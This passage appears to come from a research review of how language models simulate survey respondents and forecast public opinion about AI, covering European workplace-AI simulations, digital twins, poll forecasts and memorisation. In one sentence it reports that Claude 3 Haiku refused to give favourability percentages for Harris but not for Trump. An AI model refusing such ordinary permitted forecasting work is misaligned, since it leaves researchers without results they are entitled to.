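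All four models predicted individual answers about workplace uses less accurately than a hypothetical forecaster who knew the true average and predicted it for everyone. That forecaster's mean squared error would equal the variance of the real answers, about 0.43. Claude's error was 0.44, Gemini's 0.50, GPT's 0.53 and Grok's 0.90.

The comparison is harsh because the language models didn't know the true average, and a wrong average is costly here. Mean squared error breaks down into two parts:

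mean squared error = (mean bias)² + variance of the errors.

For Grok on workplace uses, the first part is 0.47, more than half of the total. Raising all of Claude's answers by 0.26 points would reduce its error to about 0.37, clearly better than the imaginary forecaster's 0.43. A researcher could estimate the necessary correction from a small survey of real people, but only by using questions about workplace uses. Claude needs almost no correction on general views, where its error was 0.29, compared with 0.34 for a forecaster who gives everyone the true average.

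### The right order with the wrong gaps

Researchers often care more about differences between groups than about the overall level, so D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared average scores by age and education. On general views and effects on work, the correlations between real and simulated group averages were all about 0.97 or higher, which means the simulated answers reflected which groups like the technology more. On workplace uses, the correlations were somewhat lower, from 0.83 to 0.99 for age and from 0.91 to 0.95 for education.

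Such high correlations are less impressive than they sound, because there are only four education groups and a model could put them in order just by assuming that people with more education are keener on technology. Predicting the size of the gaps between groups is harder, and the models often got it wrong. On workplace uses, the gaps between their simulated age groups were only 52% to 61% as large as the real ones. The gaps between education groups were too large, by a factor of 1.3 for Claude, 2.0 for Gemini, 2.4 for GPT and 2.8 for Grok. On general views, the models also exaggerated the age gaps, which were 1.3 to 2.1 times their true size.

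So the errors don't all go in the same direction, and a researcher couldn't correct them with one rule. A researcher relying on the simulated answers would conclude that Europeans' views on workplace AI differ strongly by education and only mildly by age. In the real data, age was among the most useful characteristics for predicting a person's answers on workplace uses, and education was among the least.

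That ranking of characteristics comes from a separate exercise, in which D'Ecclesiis and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the real answers, removed one of 18 characteristics at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. They then did the same with each language model's simulated answers. Trust in institutions ranked near the top in both the real and the simulated data, and for every language model, at least seven of the ten most important characteristics were also in the top ten for the real data.

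The models seem to have relied too much on a person's job and finances and too little on whether that person had encountered AI at work. For views on workplace uses, exposure to AI at work was the most important characteristic in the real data, but it ranked second for GPT, fourth for Claude and Gemini, and seventh for Grok. Occupation ranked ninth in the real data but third or fourth for every model. The sector a person works in ranked last in the real data and between eighth and eleventh in the simulations. For general views, financial difficulties were the least important characteristic in the real data but ranked sixth or seventh for all four models.

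Experience was associated with acceptance in the survey. Among people who knew how their employer used digital technologies to manage staff, 63% were positive about using them to allocate tasks and shifts, compared with 36% of those who didn't know, according to the European Commission. This doesn't show that familiarity makes people more accepting, since employers who explain their systems may also run better ones. But a simulation that gives experience too little weight will poorly predict how opinion differs between workplaces.

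Comparing countries is a different kind of test because it requires some knowledge of each one. Claude and Gemini did fairly well, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.73 on all three indices. GPT and Grok did worse on all three, and their correlations fell to 0.19 on workplace uses, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only 27 countries.

Denmark may help explain why opinions about workplace uses are hard to predict. Danes were the most positive in the EU about robots and AI at work in general, at 86%. But only 19% were positive about using digital technologies to monitor workers, and 2% about using them to fire workers automatically, the lowest share in the EU. In Malta, 63% were positive about monitoring, compared with 14% in Germany. A model that ranks countries by their general enthusiasm for technology would put Denmark near the top for every use and be badly wrong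 about some of them. This explanation is a guess, because the study doesn't report results for individual countries or uses.

### Could something else explain the negative bias?

Training on text written after the survey, when European opinion could have been worse, is unlikely to be a general explanation for the models' errors. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4.1 mini* gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024, ten days after the last interviews. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* gives January 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives August 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and January 2026 as the end of the training data. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast* lists Grok's cutoff as not available. GPT and Claude had nearly identical biases on workplace uses, −0.27 and −0.26, although their training text ends about a year and a half apart. Later text can hardly have caused GPT's error, so there is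 little reason to think it caused Claude's.

Training after the survey could also have had the opposite effect, by letting a model learn the published answers. The European Commission published the results on 13 February 2025 in *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). That was too late for GPT's and Gemini's training data, but Claude's could have included them. Claude had the lowest individual error on all three indices, and the published results may have helped, though they didn't remove the bias.

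The errors do not fully match what out-of-date models would produce. Eurobarometer asked some of the same questions in 2017 and 2024. Between those years, the share of Europeans expecting AI to destroy more jobs than it creates fell by 8 points, and the share who thought digital technologies were good for the economy fell by 13 points. A model that reproduced 2017 opinion would therefore overestimate both pessimism about jobs and optimism about the economy. The second error should have raised the simulated scores for general views, but only Claude's scores were too high, and only slightly.

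The restriction to people of working age is a more serious possibility. In the full survey, 47% of people in work were positive about using digital technologies to gather information on job applicants, compared with 38% of those not in work. Younger people were also more positive. If the models had ignored the profiles and portrayed a typical European of any age, their answers would have been too negative for this sample.

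The published percentages limit how much of the bias the age restriction could explain. If nobody in Europe were "very positive" about any of the eight uses, the most pessimistic assumption possible, the average for the whole public would be about 2.1. GPT's and Claude's averages for people of working age are roughly the same as that, and Gemini's and Grok's are lower. If 10% of people were very positive about each use, which is still a cautious assumption, the public's average would be above 2.2, higher than all four models' averages. The simulated workers therefore appear less accepting than the European public as a whole, including pensioners. The age restriction might explain part of the error in the milder cases, but probably not all of it, and certainly not Grok's.

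For the questions on workplace uses, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the working-age respondents because some of their answers or personal details were missing. "Don't know" counted as a missing answer, and people who say it may be less comfortable with technology. The average of 2.38 could therefore be a little too favourable as an estimate for all working-age Europeans. It is still the right figure for judging the models, because they simulated the respondents who remained.

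The strongest reservation is that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used one main prompt wording for all four models and didn't test whether a different wording would change the answers. They did vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and generated complete new samples from GPT, Gemini and Grok at a lower and a higher value. (Repeating this with Claude would have cost too much.) The average scores moved by about 0.02 points at most, so randomness has almost no effect on the bias. But a model that answers a question consistently can still answer quite differently when the wording changes.

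Before the first question, interviewers also told the real respondents that digital technologies are tools that "help people do their work more efficiently", and gave smartphones, laptops, video calls and project-management software as examples. The prompt template that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues publish omits this definition and goes straight from the profile to the questions. Its only explanation of AI at work is a note on what counts as exposure, which lists hiring, task allocation, monitoring, performance assessment and safety enforcement. A person who has just been thinking about laptops and video calls may take a milder view of "monitoring workers" than a model prompted with that list.

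The missing definition can't fully explain the bias, because most of the questions on general views also refer to "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", and three models answered those with almost no bias. The definition could still matter more for questions about monitoring or recruitment, where it is easy to imagine both harmless and sinister examples. Rerunning the simulation with the interviewers' definition included would be a simple way to test this.

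## Digital copies of American survey respondents

The European simulations gave each model a short description of a person. A model given far more information about someone might imitate that person better. A team at Columbia University tested this with *digital twins*, which are persona simulations each built from one real person's answers to earlier surveys.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, collected the answers from 2,058 American members of Prolific, the website that also supplied respondents for the British chatbot survey. They chose a sample that matched the country by age, sex and ethnicity. In early 2025 each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions, which covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to risk and products they might buy, and included classic experiments in behavioural economics. None of the measures in the survey's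 published list concerns attitudes to AI.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, then invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects from luxury goods to political donations. The team had registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance. According to Scimex's news release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, 1,784 people took part. For each one, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and told it to answer the new questions as that person.

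### What 500 answers add

Peng and colleagues measured how close each twin came to its human with

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin's and person's answers) / (range of the scale).

They then repeated the exercise with less information in the prompt.

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Average miss on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 1.5 points |
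| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 points |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.6 points |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.2 points |

The twins were 75% accurate, but the last row shows that a model that knew nothing about the person achieved nearly nine-tenths of their improvement over random answers. Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. When Toubia and colleagues repeated some of their questions a few weeks later, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, though on different tasks from those behind the 75% figure.

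The long profiles did help tell people apart. Peng and colleagues found that the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged about 0.20 across outcomes, higher than with demographic facts alone. They give an example of how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the full profiles put the two people in the right order.

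A correlation of 0.20 is low, but the questions were hard to predict by any method. A conventional statistical model stayed below 0.29 even when it used the same profiles and learned from 650 people's real answers to the new question. The twins had no real answers to that question, and the statistical model needed about 180 to do as well.

The twins' answers varied less than the real respondents' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with an empty profile (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the real respondents' answers (0.252). So even a profile of 500 answers moved the model only part of the way from its default answers to the real person's. The profiles contained little about technology, so the defaults presumably mattered even more on that topic.

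The long profiles also did not improve the estimate of the average person's answer. The twins' average was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues estimate that surveying ten real people would give roughly the same error.

### Jobs that use an algorithm to screen applicants

One of the 19 studies tested how people react when an employer uses algorithms to hire. Each of the 999 participants saw four job advertisements. Two, chosen at random, said that an algorithm would screen the applications, and the other two said that people would. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with eight statements about each job, and their twins did the same.

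The first two columns of figures show how much ratings changed when an algorithm did the screening. The last column is the twins' average rating of algorithm-screened jobs minus the people's, calculated from the published regression results.

| Statement | Change, people | Change, twins | Twins minus people, algorithm-screened jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm fosters social interaction | −0.59 | −0.09 | −0.31 |
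| The process will identify top applicants | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| The hiring policies are fair and unbiased | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Communication will be clear and transparent | −0.27 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| The process will make the job's demands clear | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| I would apply | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| I would be hired | −0.11 | −0.05 | +0.79 |
| The process will move at a reasonable pace | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.44 |

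People thought less of a firm that used a hiring algorithm, particularly as a sociable place to work, while their digital twins' opinions barely changed. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins were less averse to hiring algorithms than the people they copied were. The practical consequences look small, since people were only slightly less willing to apply for jobs where an algorithm screened applicants, and the twins reproduced that drop fairly well.

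The last column complicates the conclusion. On fairness, people gave the algorithm-screened jobs about 4.73 and the twins gave them about 4.57, so the twins were actually the harsher judges. They count as less averse because they were harsher still about the jobs with human screeners, which they rated about 4.61 against the people's 5.03. In other words, the twins took a dim view of the firm's hiring process whoever ran it. (They were nevertheless much too confident of getting the job.)

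Another possible explanation for the small reaction is that the twins gave too little weight to one line in an advertisement. Another of the 19 studies offers some support for this. In that study, a luxury product came with a "digital passport", a form of digital certification, which made people value the product more but made no difference to the twins. Peng and colleagues list this study, too, among the signs that twins are "pro-technology", but a respondent keen on technology should have liked the passport at least as much as people did. Enthusiasm for technology would explain only the first result, so indifference to the technical detail fits the two results better. The twins weren't indifferent to every detail, however. When deciding which news articles to share, they paid far more attention than people did to the number of likes.

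### Advertising that tracks its audience

In another study, about 1,200 people rated how much an advertising practice would violate their privacy, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all". Each person and their twin judged one of six practices.

| Practice | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisements and no tracking | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Untargeted advertisements | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Advertisements based only on the site being visited | 2.66 | 1.00 |
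| Targeting by group, with data kept on the user's device | 4.67 | 2.71 |
| Individual targeting, with data kept on the user's device | 4.46 | 2.82 |
| Individual targeting, with tracking across websites | 5.47 | 4.60 |

The twins rated every practice as less intrusive than people did, but ranked the practices in nearly the same order. The correlations between individual people and their twins were close to zero, except for the first three practices, where they couldn't be calculated because every twin answered 1.

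Tolerance of technology can't explain all of the gap. People averaged 1.74 even with no advertisements or tracking to tolerate, perhaps because some of them answered carelessly or distrust websites in general. If that row is the baseline, tracking across websites raised ratings by almost the same amount for people (3.73 points) and the twins (3.60). The twins differed more from people on the two practices that keep data on the user's device. Group targeting of this kind raised people's ratings by 2.92 points but the twins' by only 1.71, so the technical safeguard reduced the twins' ratings much more than people's.

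Peng and colleagues write that the twins generally view technology as a safe tool under human control. In their results on Netflix and TikTok, people chose about two of the available ways to control what the platform recommends, while the twins chose nearly five. That would fit this description, but it could also reflect distrust of the algorithm.

### Ideas from people and ideas from AI

Peng and colleagues also looked for favouritism between humans and AI. They had 200 people and their twins each propose a smartphone app to help users live more healthily. Another 1,174 people and their twins then rated the ideas for creativity on a five-point scale. Some raters knew nothing about where the ideas came from. Others knew that all the ideas they rated came from the same kind of source, either people or a language model, but not which. The rest knew the source.

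Without any information about the source, people rated the AI's ideas higher than the human ones, 3.32 to 3.20 on average, while the twins rated the human ideas higher, 3.31 to 3.21. When raters knew only that the source was an AI or a human, people rated the AI's ideas 0.07 points lower, and the twins rated the human ideas 0.07 points lower. People's ratings of the human ideas and the twins' ratings of the AI's ideas did not change significantly. Peng and colleagues call people's reaction AI aversion and the twins' reaction human aversion, and they write that the twins rated human ideas lower "due to their source".

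The study provides very little evidence that twins favour AI over people. The effects are under a tenth of a point, and they were largest among raters who could only guess at the source. People who knew for certain that an idea came from AI rated it about the same as people who knew nothing about its source. When the source was certain, twins lowered their ratings of human ideas by 0.05 points and of AI ideas by about 0.03 points. The 0.05-point reduction is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the difference of about 0.02 points between the two reductions is well within the noise.

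### A kinder view of people

The twins' optimism about other people is much clearer. In a study of 1,163 people, Peng and colleagues used questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. One question was whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful". On a scale from 1 (can't be too careful) to 3 (can be trusted), people averaged 1.73 and their twins 2.22, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The twins' answers about whether most people try to be fair were also more optimistic, by about a third of a standard deviation. The twins overestimated trust even though each profile recorded how the person had played a trust game.

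*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found a similar error in attitudes to the health care system. On two questions, the simulated respondents were about 1.4 standard deviations less distrustful than real ones.

Peng and colleagues group the answers on trust and fairness with several others as a "pro-human" bias. For example, the twins were more willing than people to pay taxes for everyone's health care, and judged people who donate to both political parties more kindly. In the hiring study, they cared more than people did about an employer's environmental record and the openness of its leaders. Many of these answers are socially desirable, and Peng and colleagues note that the twins seemed to lean towards such answers. Training an assistant to be agreeable might well produce this pattern, though the study can't separate the effects of that training from those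 of the text the model learned from.

The evidence for a general "pro-technology" bias is weaker. The team preregistered the comparisons within each study, but their analysis of ideological bias was exploratory. They picked a subset of 31 comparisons that seemed to point in a common direction, and some of those, like the digital passport, fit the label poorly.

### Why the European and American results seem to conflict

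D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that simulated Europeans' answers about employers' uses of AI were too negative by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale, depending on the model. The American digital twins' answers, by contrast, seemed to show too little concern about an algorithm reading their applications.

Much of the conflict between the European and American results comes from comparing different quantities. The European figure is a mean bias, while the American finding is how much ratings fall when an algorithm replaces a human screener. In average ratings, the American twins were also more negative than people about algorithm-screened jobs on five of the eight statements, including fairness.

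Simulated workers may rate employers' procedures too negatively in general and distinguish too little between those carried out by software and those carried out by a manager, which could explain the results of both studies. The European survey can't test this because it never asked about a human manager doing the monitoring or recruiting. The American ratings are also not fully comparable with the European answers, because they concern what a job and its hiring process would be like, not whether employers should use algorithms at all.

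The European result is also an average over eight uses of technology, only two of which concern recruitment. GPT-4.1 mini's average bias was −0.27. It is quite possible that the model was 0.1 points too favourable on each recruitment question and had an average bias of about −0.4 on the other six. For Grok, whose average bias was −0.69, the other six would have to average about −0.95, which is much harder to believe. The models with milder biases could therefore have been right or even too positive about recruitment, but checking this would require the results for each question.

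Question wording may also have contributed. The Europeans were asked whether it is good or bad for employers to use digital technologies in certain ways, which could prompt a model to recall the public argument about AI at work. The American advertisements mentioned the screening method in passing, among the duties and benefits, and the questions were about the job.

Differences between the two publics could also matter. If models portray much the same moderately wary person everywhere, they will understate worry in countries where people are more worried and overstate it where people are less worried. Americans are unusually worried about AI in general, which fits this explanation. But neither study simulated the other's public, so this remains a guess.

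The length of the profiles is a weaker explanation. Peng and colleagues found that long profiles didn't make the twins' averages more accurate overall, although they could still have shifted the answers on technology. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, reports that richer descriptions make simulated people more progressive, but it isn't clear whether that would make a twin more or less suspicious of a hiring algorithm. The relevance of the information may matter more than the amount, because the much shorter European profiles at least recorded whether a person had encountered AI at work.

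The choice of model probably explains the least. GPT-4.1 mini, which predicted more negative views than Europeans held, is a smaller version of the GPT-4.1 model behind the American twins. Three models from other companies also made the same error in Europe. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none performed significantly better overall. But they compared the models only on general measures such as accuracy and correlation, so a different model might still have reacted to the hiring algorithm more like people did.

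## Asking models to forecast the poll result directly

The studies of simulated Europeans and digital twins tested how well models role-play respondents. Other researchers have asked models to predict the poll percentages directly. Most of the published scores concern elections, the economy or the climate, so they may not show how well models forecast opinion about AI.

### A test that includes questions about AI

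The Collective Intelligence Project, in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, proposes a test that does cover opinions of AI. The real answers come from Global Dialogues, the project's own international surveys. Despite the name, the framework doesn't involve copies of individual people. The model forecasts how a whole group will answer:

1. The researchers give the model a profile of the group, such as women aged 18 to 25 in American cities, and some of the group's earlier answers. In the project's example, 70% found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% were neutral about bonds with fictional characters.
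2. They then present a question whose results the model hasn't been given: how acceptable is it to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot?
3. The model assigns a percentage to every answer option, for example 50% to "completely acceptable" and 30% to "somewhat acceptable".
4. The researchers compare these percentages with the answers that people in the group actually gave.

The project left the technical details for later announcements, but total variation distance would work as a score. For example, if there are five options, ordered from most to least acceptable, a model might predict 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% when the real shares are 30%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 15%. The distance is 25 points, because a quarter of the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. The predicted group is also friendlier to chatbots than the real one.

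The questions about pets and fictional characters could also help explain an error. A model's forecasts might overstate how much young women in cities disapprove of unusual attachments of any kind, so that its forecasts for both chatbots and fictional characters would be too negative. If only the forecast for chatbots were too negative, the error would be specific to AI. A test with only AI questions couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

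Earlier answers make the task easier, because copying the group's answers about fictional characters might give a fairly close forecast. The project is meant to measure whether forecasts improve when a model receives new information about a group, which requires a forecast made without that information. The forecast from the profile alone is also more useful for studying the model's initial assumptions about the group.

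Very narrow groups create another problem. Global Dialogues spreads its participants over dozens of countries, so there may be few young women from American cities among them. If there were 20, and half of them chose a particular answer, the standard error of that share would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points. Even a perfect forecaster would often appear to be wrong. And because the participants seem to be unusually heavy users of chatbots, a model that was right about the general public could look too pessimistic.

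The project said it aimed to create a leaderboard of models, but its announcement contains no scores. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reported that the project was sharing the framework through a series of public posts instead of a single technical paper. It also noted that there is no shared standard for when a model is "representative enough". The framework, as announced, is a good design for testing expectations about AI, but it doesn't yet show how accurate any model is.

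### Forecasts of political opinion

Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was usually more accurate when forecasting than when role-playing, and they also measured the size of its errors. They compared its results with the Cooperative Election Study, a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. The topics they discuss include health care, abortion, guns and foreign relations, but not AI.

The direct forecasts had an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.09 from the real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, that is an error of about 9 percentage points. The role-played answers were roughly twice as far from the real ones. The forecasts slightly overstated how much people in each group disagreed, while the role-played answers understated it, with an error about ten times as large.

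The forecasts were somewhat less accurate for conservatives than for moderates, but about equally accurate for men and women. Changes to the prompt made little difference. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before giving the percentages improved the overall match only marginally, and reminding it that opinion needn't follow a bell curve made its estimates of the average slightly worse.

Gong and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the size of a forecast's error before anyone checked the forecast. It used the wording of the question, the group and the type of prompt, and it explained about half of the variation in accuracy on questions it hadn't seen. The same approach failed for the role-played answers. A researcher could in principle use the statistical model to estimate how far to trust a forecast about AI, but only after training it on some similar questions,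 because a model trained on questions about abortion and gun control may predict errors poorly on questions about chatbots.

The second large test of direct forecasts covered voters' opinions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used a collection of answers that language models had given almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompt told each model to predict what percentage of voters would say in the exit polls that they viewed Harris or Trump favourably or unfavourably. Parikh and colleagues compared the forecasts with five polls from July to October 2024.

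All nine model configurations in the Harris comparison overestimated her favourability. The typical forecast was around 60%, about 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged well over 80%. For Trump, the errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and their direction varied by model and poll. Internet access didn't reliably improve the forecasts, even though pollsters were publishing new figures throughout the campaign.

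The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the models were predicting the views of people who would vote in November, while three of the five polls covered all adults. Parikh and colleagues also had to leave out models that refused to give percentages, including Claude 3 Haiku, which refused for Harris but not for Trump. But neither problem plausibly explains forecasts above 80% for a candidate whom about as many people viewed favourably as unfavourably.

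Averaging several models' forecasts wouldn't have solved the problem, because they all erred in the same direction. Good average accuracy on other topics also doesn't rule out a large error about AI, or show which direction that error would take. GPT-4o-mini did reasonably well across 84 political questions, but GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family, was more than 30 points off on one of the most-polled subjects in the country.

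### Pew's own test

Pew Research Center, whose polls supply many of the real answers in this field, published its own test on 30 September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) answers the question in its title with "not really". Pew used digital twins, and the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. This was a test of persona simulation, so it doesn't show that direct forecasts would have failed too.

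Smith (2026), a chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, describes two typical faults in simulated respondents. They exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, and they made some opinions look nearly universal. In a poll about AI, the second fault could make almost everybody appear mainly concerned when the real figure is 52%. It could just as easily make almost everybody appear ambivalent, if "equally concerned and excited" were the most likely answer for most of the profiles.

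Role-play doesn't seem to be the only cause of the difficulty with Republicans, since Gong and colleagues found a similar weakness for conservatives in direct forecasts. The result for Black adults may depend more on the method, because Gong and colleagues found about the same overall error for white and non-white groups. However, "non-white" is a broad category that could hide a problem with Black respondents.

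Other simulations have understated the differences between groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports tests of a simulation called THESEUS, which pulled every party's answers towards an even split. Its average error was 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. A simulation can come close to the national figure while misrepresenting most groups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

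Both organisations have reasons to prefer human respondents. Verasight sells surveys of real people. Pew has a policy against creating or modelling synthetic public opinion, which Deane (2026) set out in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* two days before the test appeared. These preferences aren't a good reason to dismiss the results, particularly as Pew published its prompts and the list of facts in its profiles, so other researchers can check the work.

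### What people think others think

A forecast of public opinion could also be wrong because people misjudge each other's views. Climate change is a well-documented example. Worldwide, 69% of people are willing to give 1% of their income to help address it, but people believe that only 43% are. Psychologists call this mistake *pluralistic ignorance*. The 43% is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people think.

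*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested whether models could predict these second-order beliefs, using a 2021–22 Gallup survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. For each country, four models estimated the share of the population that people there would expect to be willing to contribute. The models sometimes received only the country's name and sometimes also facts such as its wealth, its climate or the share of people who were actually willing.

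The table gives each model's average error in percentage points. The last column gives the average gap each model predicted between real and perceived willingness when it was given all the facts. The true gap was 28.7 points.

| Model | Error, country name only | Error, real willingness added | Predicted gap, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
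| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Claude's error of about 5 points roughly matched that of conventional statistical models trained on the survey's results from other countries. Its predicted gaps (real willingness minus perceived willingness) had a correlation of 0.77 with the real ones. This probably overstates its accuracy somewhat, because the prompt supplied the real willingness and Claude had to predict only the perceived willingness. All the models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access.

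So some models can predict what people wrongly believe about each other. A columnist who writes that everybody hates AI, or a forum user who complains that everyone has fallen for it, is expressing a second-order belief. If a model learns about the public mostly from such remarks, its answer to "what share of people are worried about AI?" could repeat the public's misconception about itself.

Suppose 52% of people are mainly concerned about AI, but the average person thinks 65% are (an invented figure). A model that answers 65% would look 13 points too pessimistic, even though it had learned quite accurately what people say about one another. If people instead underestimated their neighbours' concern, a model that repeated their estimate would be too optimistic. We can't tell from the climate results which error is more likely for AI.

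Powdthavee and Geiger's results do contain evidence of confusion in the other direction. When they told GPT and Gemini how many people were really willing to contribute, both models became worse at predicting how many people the public believed were willing. The models' estimates stayed too close to the true figure, as if the public were better informed than it is. This differs somewhat from mixing up the two kinds of belief from memory, because the true figure was in the prompt and may have anchored their estimates. Still, it suggests that a model's answer about one kind of belief can shift towards the other.

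Testing this for AI would require a survey in which people give their own views and guess what others think. Researchers could then ask a model to forecast the answers to both questions and compare each forecast with both results. If the model's estimate of public concern were consistently closer to people's guesses than to the real figure, that would be good evidence that it had learned what people assume the public thinks instead of what the public actually thinks.

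### Results the model may already know

A model that gives the right percentage may not have inferred it, because the figure may have been in its training data. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, for example, gathers 13 findings from five years of surveys on one web page. A model trained on that page, or on any news story about the same polls, could repeat a figure without being able to predict the answer to a slightly different question.

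Whether this matters depends on what the test is for. A memorised figure is still what the model expects, and if it is up to date, a user who wants to know how many Americans are worried about AI has no reason to complain. But it can make a model seem much better at judging the public than it is. If a fraction m of the test questions have results that the model remembers, then

average error = m × (error on remembered questions) + (1 − m) × (error on new questions).

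If a model has memorized half of the poll results, and its error is 2 points on those and 12 points on the rest, its average error is 7 points. Someone who relied on that average for a new question would expect an error of 7 points, when the likely error is about 12.

Memorisation is hard to rule out in most of the tests so far. The Cooperative Election Study came out in March 2023, seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data contained results broken down by demographic group, but accept that it could have included summaries. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) similarly points out that the early successes of digital twins came from a narrow set of known experiments and surveys that may overlap with the training data.

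Powdthavee and Geiger tested for memorisation by swapping the names of countries while leaving the other facts in place. The error changed by less than a point, whereas answers recalled from memory should have followed the names. Shuffling the figures for people's real willingness made three of the four models significantly less accurate, though it barely affected Claude, the best of them. This is decent evidence that most of the models use the facts in a prompt when given them. It is weaker evidence about forecasts made from a country's name alone, where a model has only its memory to rely on.

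THESEUS shows the pattern that memorisation would produce. According to Verasight, it came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the same contrast in the firm's earlier tests. But the more prominent questions were also highly polarised, and a simulation can get those roughly right just from the share of people who support each party. Opinions of AI don't divide so neatly by party, so simulations may do worse on them whether or not the polls were in their models' training data.

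Elections provide results that no model can have seen in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic surveys with same-day polling averages in 14 races. The synthetic surveys had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, somewhat higher than the polls' 6.4. Past voting is a good guide to Senate races, but no similar record exists when a pollster asks about something new.

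The cleanest solution is to record the predictions before anybody has answered the questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this with an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built a simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new for 2026. They registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, before the survey began, and later compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents.

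The questions covered local matters, such as neighbourhood businesses and travel, and the method was persona simulation, but the results show that a model can do more than repeat old polls. The predicted averages put the questions in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers. Half of the predicted averages were off by no more than 6% of the length of the scale.

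A few predictions were badly wrong. The simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had. It also understated disagreement, as the simulations of Europeans and Americans did, and it couldn't identify which questions would divide conservatives from liberals. Bafna and colleagues found that this was hard for any method, because the two groups differed so little on local questions that even two random halves of the real respondents didn't agree well on which questions were most divisive.

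The same procedure would work for direct forecasts about AI, but Pew's next national figure for people who are more concerned than excited would be a poor test. Even if the model gave its forecast before the survey, it could simply repeat the last result, because the figure has barely moved since 2023. A comparison of age groups would be a better test. The under-30s have now overtaken people aged 50 to 64 in concern, so a model that had only memorised the earlier polls would put these two groups in the wrong order.

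## Whether news, fiction and later training skew the expectation

Alarming headlines and films about killer robots can explain a model's errors about public opinion only if the training text portrays AI more negatively than the public sees it (a *training-text skew*). Several researchers have measured how the media portray AI, though mostly without training data in mind. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether these portrayals affect a model's estimates of public opinion about AI.

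### Most news about AI isn't hostile

For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models label the tone of the 8,924 articles that were mainly about AI. In North America, an article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. The North American articles also contained more lessons about risk, greed and exploitation, and fewer about progress and cooperation.

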